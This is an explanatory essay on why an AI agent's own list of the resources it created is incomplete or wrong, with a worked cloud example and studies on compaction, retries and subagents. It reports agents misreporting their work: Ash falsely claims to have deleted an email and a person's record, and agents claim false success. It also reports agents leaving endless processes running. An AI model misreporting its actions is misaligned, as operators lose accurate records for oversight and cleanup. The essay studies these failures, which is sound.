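# Why an AI agent's own list of the resources it created cannot be relied on

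## What the inventory is for and how it can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model that works through repeated tool calls, such as shell commands and requests to a cloud provider, with little human direction. Much of that work creates resources that can outlast the task, such as machines, disks, databases, credentials, accounts, scheduled jobs and running processes. Operators sometimes reset an agent by ending its run and starting again without its accumulated context, and often they revoke its credentials and remove its resources at the same time. Before a reset, they may ask the agent what it created and what state each resource is in. The answer, called a self-reported inventory, is a language model's statement about its own past actions, and it can omit existing resources or list ones that don't exist.

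*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) records how routine requests to AI agents leave resources behind. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 working with a small group of agents and trying to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging, memory files, a scheduler and a command line. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer, rented from a hosting company) with 20 GB of storage. Four of the agents used Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They could run any shell command, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own instruction files.

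In two tests, agents set up processes that would run indefinitely, though neither request called for anything permanent. In one, a researcher asked the agent Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and then watch the file for staleness. Ash started two background scripts, one to monitor the file and one to update it, announced "Setup Complete!" and moved on. Both scripts were infinite loops. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed the problems, including that the processes would be hard to kill later, but left the two existing ones running. In the other test, a researcher told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to keep responding to each other's messages, and Flux scheduled a job to poll for new messages indefinitely.

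The first version of *Agents of Chaos* reported that the exchange between Ash and Flux lasted nine days or more. The later web edition, which links its cases to raw logs, reports that it lasted about an hour, after which the agents stopped their own relay jobs. The web edition still includes the two endless scripts and the polling job, so the correction does not change the finding about what the agents created. The error is some reason to trust logs over anyone's account, including a human's. The study also gives no rates. It was meant to find single counterexamples, the researchers were often trying to provoke failures, and OpenClaw's scheduler was buggy enough that jobs frequently failed to run.

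### How an agent leaves things behind

The model receives a text containing its instructions, a description of its tools and the history so far, and it writes a request, such as a command to create a virtual machine. A separate, ordinary program runs the command and adds the output to the text. The output may be an identifier or an error message, or it may be empty. The model then reads the longer text and writes its next request. Unless the agent runs a new query, anything it later says about its own actions is based on that text, and only on as much of it as fits in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once.

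*Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compares the four usual ways to create cloud resources: code that calls the provider's programming library, typed commands, templates that declare the desired end state and leave the steps to a tool, and clicks in the provider's web portal. All four end in the same kind of low-level request to the provider. The paper's success rates are out of date because they come from models of the GPT-4 generation, but its step counts are still useful. Creating virtual machines took the command-line prototype 1.6 steps on average and the web-portal prototype 46, so the length of an agent's history is a poor guide to how much it created. A virtual machine also needs other resources, such as a network interface and a network, and a single template can declare all of them.

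Stopping the agent ends only the loop of requests. Programs, delegated work and scheduled tasks carry on, so Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, wants shutdown to rest on protected records of what the agent started, followed by a check for remaining processes and access. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes the same pattern as agents "spawning children that outlive their parent", with costs that become visible only afterwards. Software around the agent does not always clean up either. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which treats agents as if they were operating systems, Claude and Gemini leave background processes behind, and long-lived background programs have no unified registry or teardown.

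*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), a design proposal, describes an orderly ending in which the system cancels requests still in flight, revokes tokens, closes sessions and writes a final audit record. If it cannot cancel a request, it records a plan for repairing the effects. Operators without such a system fall back on asking the agent.

Operators have understandable reasons to ask the agent. It answers in seconds and in plain language, it may know what each item was for, and after the reset its context is gone. Reading the history instead is slow. Agents of Chaos' *Memory Dashboard* (2026) shows 2,489 tool calls by Ash on 1 February alone, and 48 separate sessions three days later. Sometimes the operator does not know where to look. Smith's *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services* (2026) describes a software executive whose agent fixed a fault on his machine, subscribed him to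 Amazon cloud services he had not requested, and left him unsure what else it had touched. The executive's company makes a tool for monitoring agents, so the story also serves as marketing, but an inventory is supposed to resolve this kind of uncertainty.

### Plan, log and report

An agent's work leaves a plan of what it set out to do, a log kept by the systems it acted on, and a report of what it told somebody afterwards. An inventory is a report, and it may be closer to the plan than to the log, though readers tend to take it for a copy of the log.

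In one case from Shapira and colleagues' study, the agent Ash's report matched its plan but not the actual state of the mailbox. A researcher had emailed Ash a secret and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it proposed resetting the whole account, which it said would delete every email. After the researcher confirmed twice, Ash ran the reset and claimed that the secret was deleted. The reset had wiped only the email setup on Ash's own machine, and Ash's owner found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

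In a second case, Ash assured a researcher who had complained about his privacy that it had deleted his details and that "the record is gone". It had removed names from its memory files, but the conversation containing them was still in its context, and a colleague caught it recognising the man. Shapira and colleagues list such discrepancies among the study's recurring patterns and note that when an agent misstates the outcome of its actions, it produces a false record of the system's state, which people and other programs may then act on.

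Researchers address this by scoring the action and the statement separately. *HINTBench* (2026) is a benchmark built from agents' trajectories (full sequences of messages, tool calls and results). Its annotators label a risky action at the step where it happens and a wrong account of it at the step where the agent gives it. Their label "state false report" applies when an agent receives a failure, a partial result or an unknown outcome and reports success. For example, if three of five files upload and the agent reports that all five did, the upload and the report count as separate events.

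Checking an agent's inventory requires an independent record from a system that the agent does not write to and cannot alter, such as a cloud provider's own log of requests. Some independent records keep past events, while others show only the current state and can miss what happened earlier. In the experiments in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), planted code left a marker file when it ran. One agent deleted the marker, so the final state of the workspace no longer showed that the code had run, but the file-system log did. Such logs also contradicted final reports in which agents denied that the code had run.

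Wrong reports are common enough that several papers have studied them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for a claim of completion that the system's state contradicts. On AppWorld, a suite of tasks in personal apps, false success made up 75.8% of failures among agent designs that signal completion explicitly. This figure does not measure how often agents fail. Users also complain about wrong reports. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counts 679 reports (10.3%) of agents misrepresenting the actions they had performed and 213 (3.2%) of agents misrepresenting the state of their local environment. People who post complaints are not a random sample of users, so these figures are weak evidence of agents' error rates. The problem did not end with the models of early 2026. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic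 scores "false completion claims" in the published safety documents for its Claude 5 models, and that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours of GPT-5.6.

### Missing entries and false entries

A missing entry is a resource that exists but is absent from the inventory. A false entry is an item in the inventory that does not exist or that nobody ever created. Two measures go with them. If E is the set of resources that exist at the reset and L is the set of items on the list, then

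recall = |L ∩ E| / |E|

precision = |L ∩ E| / |L|

Missing entries lower the inventory's recall, which is the share of existing resources that it lists. False entries lower its precision, which is the share of listed items that exist. If fifty machines exist and the inventory lists only one of them, its precision is 100% and its recall is 2%.

Jarvis, another agent in Shapira and colleagues' study, is a small real example, though it was listing emails rather than resources. A researcher asked it for all emails from a 12-hour window and got six. When he asked it to cross-check, it returned the complete list of 18. The first answer had a recall of 33% (6/18), and nothing in it indicated that 12 emails were missing. Jarvis could correct the list because it could still read the mailbox, but an agent can't recheck its list this way after someone has revoked its credentials.

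An inventory also lists each item's current state, which can be wrong even when the name is right. If an entry reads "database, deleted" but the database is still running, no one will remove it, just as if the entry were missing. Ash's claim about the email was this kind of error.

### A worked example

In this invented case, an agent has spent some days building a small data service in a company's cloud account, and the operator wants to reset it. Twelve resources exist when the operator asks for an inventory, but the agent lists six items.

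| Resource | In the agent's inventory? | If nobody removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | Yes | Keeps running and costing money |
| The machine's disk | No | Keeps its data and its storage bill |
| The machine's network interface | No | Occupies a network address |
| Storage bucket (a container for files) | Yes | Keeps its files |
| Database | Yes | Keeps its data and its bill |
| Second database, made by a retry | No | Sits idle at the price of the first |
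| Access key | No | Lets its holder go on acting in the account |
| Scheduled job | Yes | Goes on firing |
| Log store | No | Keeps old logs at a small cost |
| Function deployed by a subagent | No | Runs whenever something calls it |
| Service account (a login for programs) | Yes | Remains usable as an identity |
| Firewall rule | No | Leaves a port open |
| Monitoring dashboard | Yes, but it was never built | Nothing to remove |

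A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. The function is a small program that the cloud provider runs on demand. The list includes five of the twelve resources and misses seven, so recall is 5/12, or 42%. Five of the six listed items exist and one does not, so precision is 5/6, or 83%. An entry can be missing because the agent never saw the resource, because the resource's creation dropped out of the context or the summary, because the agent misreported a tool result, or, conceivably, because the agent withheld it.

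The operator is in a worse position than these figures suggest, because only precision is easy to measure. It takes six lookups, one to check whether each listed item exists. Measuring recall requires knowing that the agent created twelve resources, and the inventory does not contain that number. An operator who checks the list will find five items that exist and one that does not, and may well conclude that the agent was a little careless but mostly right.

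At best, a false entry makes someone waste time searching for a resource that doesn't exist. But someone may also believe for months that the service has a monitoring dashboard when it doesn't. Entries can also be too vague to identify a resource. If the list has one line reading "database" and the account holds two databases, the operator can't tell which one the agent meant without the provider's identifier, and may delete the one holding the live data.

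Recall also depends on what counts as one resource. If an operator counts the disk and the network interface as parts of the machine, there are ten resources, and the same list has a recall of 50%. Counting this way is defensible if deleting the machine also deletes its parts, which depends on the provider and the settings. Comparisons of recall between agents or studies mean little unless they count resources the same way.

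A more serious problem with a plain count is that it gives every resource the same weight. The list omits both the log store and the access key. The log store takes up space but can do nothing by itself. The access key is a secret string that lets anyone who presents it make requests in the account's name. Suppose the agent issued the key on the company's main account, so that deleting the listed service account does not disable it. If the operator then deletes the machine, the bucket and everything else on the list, the key still works. A forgotten script, or anyone who finds a copy of the key in an old file, can use it with whatever permissions it carries, including permission to create new resources.

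If the agent had added either the log store or the key to its list, recall would have risen to 6/12, or 50%. Weighting the resources distinguishes the two omissions. If the key has a weight of 10 and every other resource has a weight of 1, the total is 21, and the actual inventory covers 5/21 of it, or 24%. Adding the log store would raise that to 29%, and adding the key would raise it to 71%. The 10 is arbitrary, and the right weight depends on more than the type of resource. A key that can only read one empty bucket is harmless, while a log store that is full of customer records, or that holds the only evidence of what the agent did, should have a weight above 1. However, the operator can set weights only for resources she knows about, and the key is not on the agent's list.

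## Resources the agent never saw itself create

Even an honest agent with perfect memory of its history would give an incomplete inventory, because the text that tools return to it leaves out some of the resources its actions create. In the worked example, this explains five of the seven missing resources: the machine's disk, its network interface, the log store, the second database and the subagent's function. The other two, the access key and the firewall rule, did appear in the agent's context. Such an agent would therefore have listed seven of the twelve resources, a recall of 58%, and would have had no reason to suspect that any were missing.

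### Resources that come with other resources

A request to a cloud provider usually names one resource, but the provider often creates several. According to the documentation for Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, the standard command for creating a virtual machine also creates a disk and a network interface. Unless the caller supplies existing ones, it creates a virtual network, a public address and a set of firewall rules as well. The default reply gives the machine's identifier, location, power state and addresses, but does not name the disk or the network interface. Deleting the machine later may leave the disk and the networking resources in place, depending on the settings and the method of deletion.

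An agent may well know from its training that a virtual machine has a disk, but it can't learn from training the identifier of a particular machine's disk or whether that disk will outlast the machine. An entry such as "and presumably a disk" is better than nothing, but nobody can delete a disk from that description alone.

Some dependent resources appear only after the agent has moved on. On Lambda, Amazon's service for running small functions on demand, each function by default writes its logs to a log group, a container for log records. Lambda creates the log group when the function first runs, which may be hours after the agent deployed it. The reply to the deployment request can contain at most the log group's future name. Deleting the function leaves the log group in place, and by default Amazon keeps the logs indefinitely. The log store in the worked example appeared this way when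 a scheduled job first ran.

The same delay occurs in Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs programs across many machines, but with a more expensive resource. When a user asks Kubernetes to make a program reachable from outside, on most clouds it creates a load balancer, a separately billed resource that distributes incoming traffic. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the load balancer is created asynchronously, and its details appear later in a status field. An agent that submits the request but never reads that field has no record of the load balancer's address.

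### Timeouts, retries and second copies

Suppose the agent asks for a database. The provider creates it, but the reply arrives late or not at all, and the agent's client program stops waiting. The agent sees only a timeout error, which it would also have seen if the request had never reached the provider or if the provider had received it and failed. The agent reasonably tries again and succeeds, so there are now two databases. Its history contains one failure and one success, so a list that accurately reflects that history includes only one database. This is how the worked example came to have a second database that the agent didn't list.

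Engineers prevent such duplicates by making requests idempotent, so that sending a request twice has the same effect as sending it once. The client generates a unique string, called an idempotency token, and attaches it to the request. The provider stores the token with the result. If another request arrives with the same token, the provider returns the stored result instead of creating another resource. Amazon's EC2 service, which rents out virtual machines, accepts such tokens and rejects a request that reuses a token with different parameters.

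The token prevents duplicates only if the retry carries the original one. Client software often generates a new token for each command, which protects automatic retries within that command but not a retry by an agent that reads the timeout message and issues the command again. Unique names offer a weaker safeguard. If the provider doesn't allow two databases with the same name, a retry with the old name fails with an "already exists" error, and the agent can at least learn from it that the first attempt worked. If the agent picks a new name, it gets a second database and no error.

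Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sandman*, measured how many resources can be left behind when callers give up early. Sandman is a service at Amazon that supplies sandboxes, isolated environments where coding agents run commands during training. Each sandbox is a pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs programs. Before the team fixed the fault, a caller that cancelled a request after Kubernetes had accepted it also skipped the cleanup. The pod then started with no caller waiting for it, while a retry created another one.

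In a stress test, the logs recorded 13,516 pods over the life of the job. Sandman's pod manager deleted 7,612 of them, which left 5,904 for Kubernetes to remove when the job ended. Up to 1,723 of the remaining pods may have been in legitimate use, so at least 4,181, or about 31% of all the pods recorded, were surplus near the end of the job.

The infrastructure software leaked these pods. No model requested them or reported on them, so the figure doesn't measure how truthful models are. It also comes from a stress test, so it doesn't show how often the fault occurs in ordinary use. But the software was sending the same kind of request that an agent sends, and an agent that read only the replies to its requests would have lost the pods too.

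Yan and colleagues also cancelled requests at random moments within ten seconds of sending them. OpenSandbox, an open-source alternative, left sandboxes running for 191 of 215 cancelled requests, while Sandman and another open-source system left none. The researchers had set OpenSandbox's sandboxes to last four hours instead of the default ten minutes, so with default settings the leftover sandboxes should have expired much sooner.

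A pod could also outlive its caller without a cancellation. Kubernetes sometimes stored a pod and then returned an error, so the caller assumed that no pod existed. A deletion could also fail, or its confirmation could get lost, and the caller would assume that the pod was gone. An agent in that position would list a running resource as deleted.

Sandman now finishes creating a pod even if the caller has cancelled, then either keeps it for another caller or deletes it. It doesn't resend a shell command that timed out, because the command may already have done part of its work. An agent that reruns a timed-out setup script risks repeating that work, since ordinary shell commands have no idempotency token.

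### Processes and files that a command leaves behind

A command can start other programs, called child processes, and these can keep running after the command finishes. The agent receives the command's output, which seldom lists these processes.

*MemMux* (Muku, 2026) describes a coding agent as a tree of processes, with the main program at the root and, below it, a shell, test runners, programs that analyse code and sometimes a web browser. If someone kills only the root, its children keep running, but the operating system reassigns them to a general-purpose parent process, which removes the link showing which agent they belonged to. A cleanup program therefore has to identify the whole tree while the root is still running.

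Muku first tested this with simple stand-ins for agents, each with one child process. Killing only the root processes stranded one child when there was one agent and ten when there were ten. The ten held 303 MiB of memory in total. He then killed three real Claude Code sessions while they were working, which stranded three processes holding 525 MiB. Neither MemMux, his own tool for supervising agents, nor tmux, a widely used program for running many terminal sessions, left any processes behind in these tests. The trials were small and Muku was evaluating his own product, but tmux did as well as MemMux on this measure, which makes the result more believable.

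Some processes detach from their parent while the agent is still running. Muku planted ten of these, and MemMux detected all ten. However, MemMux checks the process tree only once per second, and it can recognise a detached process only if an earlier check found that process under an agent. It therefore never detects a process that detaches before the first check after it starts.

Coding agents' tools for managing background tasks differ in how well they work. *Ring-0 by Default* tested three products with the same underlying model, so the differences come from the software around the model. In all five runs with Claude Code, the stop tool reported success and removed the task from its list while the process kept running. OpenAI's Codex CLI stopped the process correctly. Google's Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them, and its identifiers referred to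 a shell wrapped around the process instead of the process itself. These results apply to specific versions, and the researchers notified the vendors. With the tested version of Claude Code, an honest agent would wrongly tell its operator that it had stopped the task, because the stop tool had reported success.

Commands can also change files without the agent seeing it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs a routine build command on a project with a malicious dependency. A script inside the dependency reads the user's secret login key and changes the user's command-line configuration. The user who approved the command saw only an ordinary build, and the agent doesn't find out what the script did either.

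The study collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. For the 207 reports that described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, Zhong and colleagues recorded how the agent reacted, where this was known. In 68% of those cases, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it recognised the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account. 42% of the reports involved harm outside the project directory, for instance to system files or personal documents, where a search of the project would not find it.

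People chose to publish these reports, which concern damage more than newly created resources, so 68% is not an estimate of how often inventories fail. The figure also doesn't separate agents that could not have known from agents that had the evidence and overlooked it. In the same study, Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that shows an agent what each command changed and lets it undo the change. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task. This suggests that agents often fail to report side effects because nothing shows them the effects.

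### Work done by subagents

A subagent works in its own context, and the agent that started it usually receives only a final report. Suppose the agent in the worked example asks a subagent to show uploaded pictures as thumbnails. The subagent deploys a function to shrink the pictures, tests it, and reports that thumbnails now work. The report is true and answers the request. The function's name is in the subagent's history, but the first agent has never seen that name, so it cannot list the function.

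A subagent can create many resources with the full authority its parent delegates, and the parent gets back only text. In all 45 runs in *Ring-0 by Default*, a subagent could write files outside its workspace exactly when its parent could. The experiments didn't measure how often the returned text omits resources, but omissions seem likely, because a subagent asked for thumbnails has no particular reason to mention the resources it created to make them.

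The parent can ask every subagent to end its report with the identifiers of everything it created. In the worked example, this would have put the function on the parent's list, but not the function's log group, which the subagent may never have seen either. It also doesn't help when a subagent crashes before it reports. If subagents start further subagents, each one has to include its own subagents' complete lists in its report.

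### Long results that arrive as a preview

Even when a tool names every resource it created, the agent may not read the names. Some tool results run to hundreds of thousands of characters. To save space in the context window, the software around the model often writes a long result to a file and gives the model only a short preview or a pointer to it. If a deployment tool creates sixty resources and the preview shows the first twenty, the agent has to open the file to learn about the other forty.

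Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, tested whether agents open such files. They gave agents 158 multiple-choice questions that required running a geochemistry simulator, whose reports could exceed 800,000 characters. In one condition, the agent received the report directly, shortened only if it was longer than 100,000 characters. In another, it received a table of contents and could read any lines of the report. With the table of contents, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 left the report unopened in 42% to 60% of runs, compared with about 10% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

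Most of the agents that skipped the report read an output file they had set up themselves rather than guessing, and that file typically held the same result with more digits. The comparison with inventories is therefore loose, and newer models may behave differently. Still, an agent that has deployed resources from a template could similarly consult the template instead of the deployment tool's output. The template contains what the agent asked for but nothing that the provider added, so the agent would miss every dependent resource.

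When Zhang and colleagues told the agents to answer from the simulator's report, skipping fell to zero for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and to 1.6% for GPT-5.1. Operators could likewise tell an agent to read deployment output in full before it writes an inventory.

That instruction works only if the agent can tell when a result is incomplete. Yan and colleagues found that kubectl, the standard command-line tool for Kubernetes, sometimes cut results short and still reported success. They also reproduced a fault that made an early file-reading tool stop after 2,000 lines. Agents overwrote the complete files with edits based on these partial reads, and 408 such edits discarded 655,315 lines. If a list of resources were cut off in the same way, the agent would treat the partial list as complete.

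### Asking the provider what exists now

The agent can query the provider instead of relying on its history. In the worked example, listing all disks, network interfaces, log stores, databases and functions in the account would reveal all five unseen resources and their identifiers. An operator who wants an inventory from an agent should ask it to run these queries while its credentials still work. The resulting list can be far better than one from memory, but it has gaps too.

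An agent can list only what it has permission to read, and permission to create something doesn't always include permission to see what else exists. The account Sandman ran under could create and delete pods in its own area of the cluster, but during one check it could not query how many copies of a shared service were running. An agent can at least see a refusal, but Azure's search service for resources returns no results for objects the caller may not read, according to Microsoft's documentation. The agent then gets the same empty list whether there are no databases or three that it isn't allowed to see.

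Queries are also limited in scope. Amazon divides most of its services into geographical regions, and a request for the machines in one region doesn't return those in another. An agent that once created a test machine in Frankfurt won't find it by querying only Virginia. A query to one account or provider likewise misses resources in another. Each type of resource typically needs its own query as well, so the agent won't find a log store unless it thinks to look for one. A provider's list of virtual machines also doesn't include the processes running inside them. In Shapira and colleagues' study, an agent named Ash started two endless scripts. Such a list would have shown the machine they ran on, but not the scripts.

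A resource can also appear after the request for it has timed out. During Sandman's largest scale-up, 48 requests that had exceeded their time limit later produced working sandboxes. An agent that checks immediately after a timeout may find nothing and conclude that the request failed. It then sends another request and is no longer looking for the first resource when it appears.

The most serious limit is that a list of what exists now generally doesn't establish who created each item. Suppose the account in the worked example also holds 30 resources that belong to the operator's colleagues. A complete query returns 42 items, of which 12 are the agent's. If the agent copies all 42 into its inventory, it misses nothing, but an operator who deletes everything on the list will destroy 30 resources that other people need. If the agent keeps only the items it recognises, it drops the five that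 it never saw itself create, and its inventory is no more complete than it was before the query.

Yan and colleagues' tests show that cleanup code can delete another owner's resource when it guesses at ownership. They set up a conflict in which a request failed because another owner already had a pod of the same name. One version of the cleanup code responded to any error by deleting the pod with that name, and it deleted the other owner's pod in all 40 trials. Sandman's final version attaches an identifier to each request and deletes a pod only if the identifier matches, and it left the other owner's pod alone in all 40 trials.

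Agents can do something similar with tags, labels a provider stores alongside a resource. If the agent tags everything it creates with the name of its task, a later query can separate its resources from everyone else's. But tags don't automatically spread to dependent resources. On EC2, a request for a new machine specifies tags separately for each type of resource, so the machine's disk isn't tagged unless the request tags it too. Amazon's general search by tag returns only resources that have a tag or once had one. The agent's tag is therefore most likely to be missing from resources the agent didn't know it was creating, and the operator needs a log of who made which request to attribute those.

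## Earlier actions lost from the agent's context

The agent in the worked example created its access key on its first day of work and read the reply that named the key. When the operator asks for the inventory several days later, that reply is no longer in the text that the model reads, so the agent leaves the key off its list.

### How the context shrinks

A long task eventually fills the context window. Many agents shorten the history well before that, because models reason less accurately over long inputs even when all the relevant information is there. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's recommendation to do this at as few as 5,000 to 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for some kinds of work. Claude Fable 5, by comparison, can read a million tokens at once.

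The simplest method is truncation, which removes part of the history and leaves the rest unchanged. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveys how existing products do this. One OpenAI interface has a setting that keeps only the most recent messages, and LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, can drop the oldest ones. Such rules ignore what a message contains, so the record of a key created on the first day is removed early. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, can remove the output of old tool calls. If only the output is removed, the agent may still see that it asked for a key, but not which key it received.

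The more common method is compaction, in which a model writes a summary that replaces the history. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI both use it. Claude Code does too, but it first tries measures that take less compute, such as compressing long tool outputs.

An agent also loses its history when a new session begins, which can happen dozens of times in a day, as it did with Ash. The new session starts with its instructions and any notes an earlier session saved. These notes can omit the same things as a compaction summary, and if the earlier session crashed, there may be no notes.

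### One compaction, step by step

Suppose that on the first day the agent creates an access key to test whether a script can upload files to the storage bucket. The provider returns the key's identifier and secret string. The upload works, and the agent moves on to the database and the scheduled job. By the third day the history has passed its limit, and the software around the model starts a compaction.

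The summarising model receives a fixed instruction and the whole history, including the operator's messages, the agent's own messages, and every command with its result. For the experiments in *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) instructed the model to write a concise summary of a given length, such as 10% of the original, and to preserve "key facts, decisions, tool call results, and context needed for continuing the conversation".

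In the example, the summary might read: "The storage bucket is live and uploads work. The database is running. The scheduled job fails with a permission error, which is the next thing to fix." The agent then continues from its original instructions and this summary. The full history may still be on disk, but the model no longer reads it.

This summary is accurate and a good basis for fixing the scheduled job. It omits the key because the upload test is over and the next step doesn't need it. The key's identifier is an arbitrary string that appeared once, so it can easily seem unimportant. The summarising model may also leave out a credential because copying secrets into notes is bad practice, and drop the harmless identifier along with it.

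The bucket and the database stay in the summary because the agent is still using them. Compaction therefore tends to remove mentions of resources the agent has finished with, which are often the ones that most need cleaning up. In the worked example, losing the key reduces the resources the agent could list from seven to six, so recall falls from 58% to 50%. If the key has a weight of 10, as it did earlier, recall falls from 76% to 29%.

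### Why the report cannot make up for the loss

Once the key is gone from the context, neither honesty nor careful wording can bring it back. Take two histories, A and B, which are identical except that the agent created an access key in A and not in B. Suppose that compaction turns both into the same text, c. If the agent answers the request for an inventory, q, from its context alone, then

P(report | A, q) = P(report | c, q) = P(report | B, q)

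The same context gives the same distribution of reports, so a report cannot help the operator tell whether A or B happened. Any doubt the agent expresses doesn't help either, because a remark such as "I may have created other credentials" is equally likely after A and B.

Let p be the probability that the report lists the key. After A, the report has a missing entry with probability 1 − p, and after B, it has a false entry with probability p, so the two error rates always add up to 1. A different prompt or a more cautious model can change p, but lowering one error rate raises the other. The agent can avoid this tradeoff only by getting new information, for example by querying the provider or opening a saved file.

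Tirmazi and colleagues compare compaction to a problem in which one person sees all the data and sends a single message of limited length to another person, who must then answer a question the sender did not know in advance. They prove that the shortest compacted context that achieves a given accuracy is as long as the shortest message that does so, which means known results about such messages also apply to compaction. For example, a context that must support a correct answer about any possible item has to determine the whole list exactly. If the items are arbitrary strings, this takes about as much space as the list itself.

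They also tested a real compaction service, Anthropic's, with Claude Opus 4.8. They put 15,000 web addresses into the context and told the model that, after compaction, it would have to say whether particular addresses had been on the list. Then they asked about 100 addresses from the list and 100 that were not on it. They ran the test three times.

| Run | Listed addresses it failed to recognise | Unlisted addresses it wrongly accepted | Sum |
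|---|---|---|---|
| First | 97% | 4% | 101% |
| Second | 79% | 28% | 107% |
| Third | 63% | 48% | 111% |
| Without compaction | 4% | 0% | 4% |

After compaction, the sums are close to the 100% expected if the context holds no information about individual items. The model mostly answered no in the first run and yes more often in the third, which reduced one kind of error but increased the other. Its summaries described the list in general terms and noted that it could not store every address.

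Of the results in this area, this one comes closest to measuring an inventory, because it concerns which items were on a list rather than whether the agent finished a task. But 15,000 addresses are an extreme case. The summaries had less than one bit of space per address, and at that size even a Bloom filter, a data structure designed to test whether an item is in a set, would have given wrong answers about a third of the time. Twelve resource identifiers of 20 characters each take up only 240 characters, which fit easily in a summary of a few pages. The agent in the worked example therefore lost its key because the summarising model left it out, not for lack of space.

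### Several compactions in a row

A long task can go through many compactions, each working on the output of the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that each compaction keeps an item with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that the item survives five compactions is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

The agent in the worked example saw seven resources. On these assumptions, its context would still include about four of them after five compactions, with about a 2.5% chance of including all seven.

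Real compactions are unlikely to be independent, because an item that looked unimportant once will probably look unimportant again. Suppose instead that half the items are in constant use and are always kept, while each compaction keeps an idle item with probability 0.8. The first compaction still keeps 90% of all items on average. After five, every item in use remains but only about 33% of the idle ones do, so the average across all items would overstate the chance that an old, unused access key is still in the context.

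These probabilities are invented. Tirmazi and colleagues list the effect of repeated compaction as an open problem, but they note that a later compaction can't restore what an earlier one discarded. Codex also shows users a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

### How much summaries omit and distort

*CompAct-Bench* tested how well twelve recent models summarise an agent's history. The researchers, from Fudan University, Tencent and Tsinghua University, collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, including 79 web research tasks, 96 software repairs and 25 office tasks involving files and tools. They stopped a successful run of each task after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps and had each model compress the history to about 10% of its length. The same agent then continued from the summary, with the files and programs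 in the state they were in when the run stopped. It could take only as many further actions as the original run had needed.

The agent completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, ranging from 46.0% with summaries by the worst of the twelve models to 68.5% with summaries by the best, Claude Opus 5. In each group of tasks, more than 90% of the failures came from running out of actions. The action limit was tight, and the researchers had picked tasks that the agent had already solved, so some of the drop may come from the limit and not from the summaries. These percentages measure task success, which doesn't show whether a summary listed the resources the agent had created, because an agent can succeed without that list or fail with it.

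In a second analysis in the same study, GPT-5.6 Sol listed the information the agent would need to continue each task, about 28 items per task, and then checked every summary against this list. The summaries preserved 69.1% of the items, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%. The researchers reviewed a subset of the model's judgements by hand.

The 69.1% isn't an estimate of an inventory's recall. Compression to 10% is severe, and a product that keeps more of the history may lose less. But the list contained only information the agent needed to continue. An access key from a finished test would not be on such a list, and a summariser that drops a quarter of what the agent needs is probably even less likely to keep the key.

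Omissions were over four times as common as distortions, which suggests that compaction causes more missing entries than false ones. *Slipstream* tested smaller models and found that omissions accounted for about 90% of the failures that compaction caused. But distortions can do more damage. In one of *Slipstream*'s examples, an agent was supposed to remove calls to a function from one file and leave another file alone. The summary turned this into an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the program. A similar distortion in an inventory could list a database as deleted when the agent had only planned to delete it.

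A lost record can also lead an agent to create duplicate resources. Among the failed runs in *CompAct-Bench*, the agent was 18.2 percentage points more likely to repeat completed work if the summary had omitted an important fact. This is a correlation, but a causal link is plausible. For example, an agent with no record of creating a database may create another, and then list only the new one.

### Why the agent does not notice

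After compaction, the agent has nothing to compare the summary with. Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) write in *Beyond Compaction* that nobody can detect errors in a summary from the compacted context alone. They did not test this, but for omissions it follows from the argument about histories A and B. A distortion might contradict something else in the summary, but if a key is left out, nothing in the summary shows that it is missing.

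*Slipstream* avoids the problem by checking the summary before the agent relies on it. While one process writes the summary, the agent continues to work from the full history, taking an average of 2.1 more steps in web research and 3.7 in software repair. A model then checks whether the summary contains the facts that those steps relied on and supports the same plan. If it doesn't, the system repairs the summary before using it.

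With this check, agents completed up to 8.8 percentage points more tasks than with ordinary compaction. When Chen, Pan and colleagues ran the two processes in parallel without the judge, the success rate stayed close to that of ordinary compaction, so the gain came from the check. The models were small, with 9 and 36 billion parameters, and the gain was again in task success.

The check works because most errors that affect a task do so quickly. In software repair, 88% of them first showed in the agent's behaviour within three steps, and in web research all of them did within two. These figures exclude omissions that never affect the task. The agent in the worked example won't need its access key in the next three steps, or at any time before the operator asks for an inventory, so a judge that looks only at the next steps would accept the summary without the key. A check designed for inventories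 would have to examine earlier steps instead, for example by collecting the identifiers from every reply to a creation request and confirming that each one appears in the summary.

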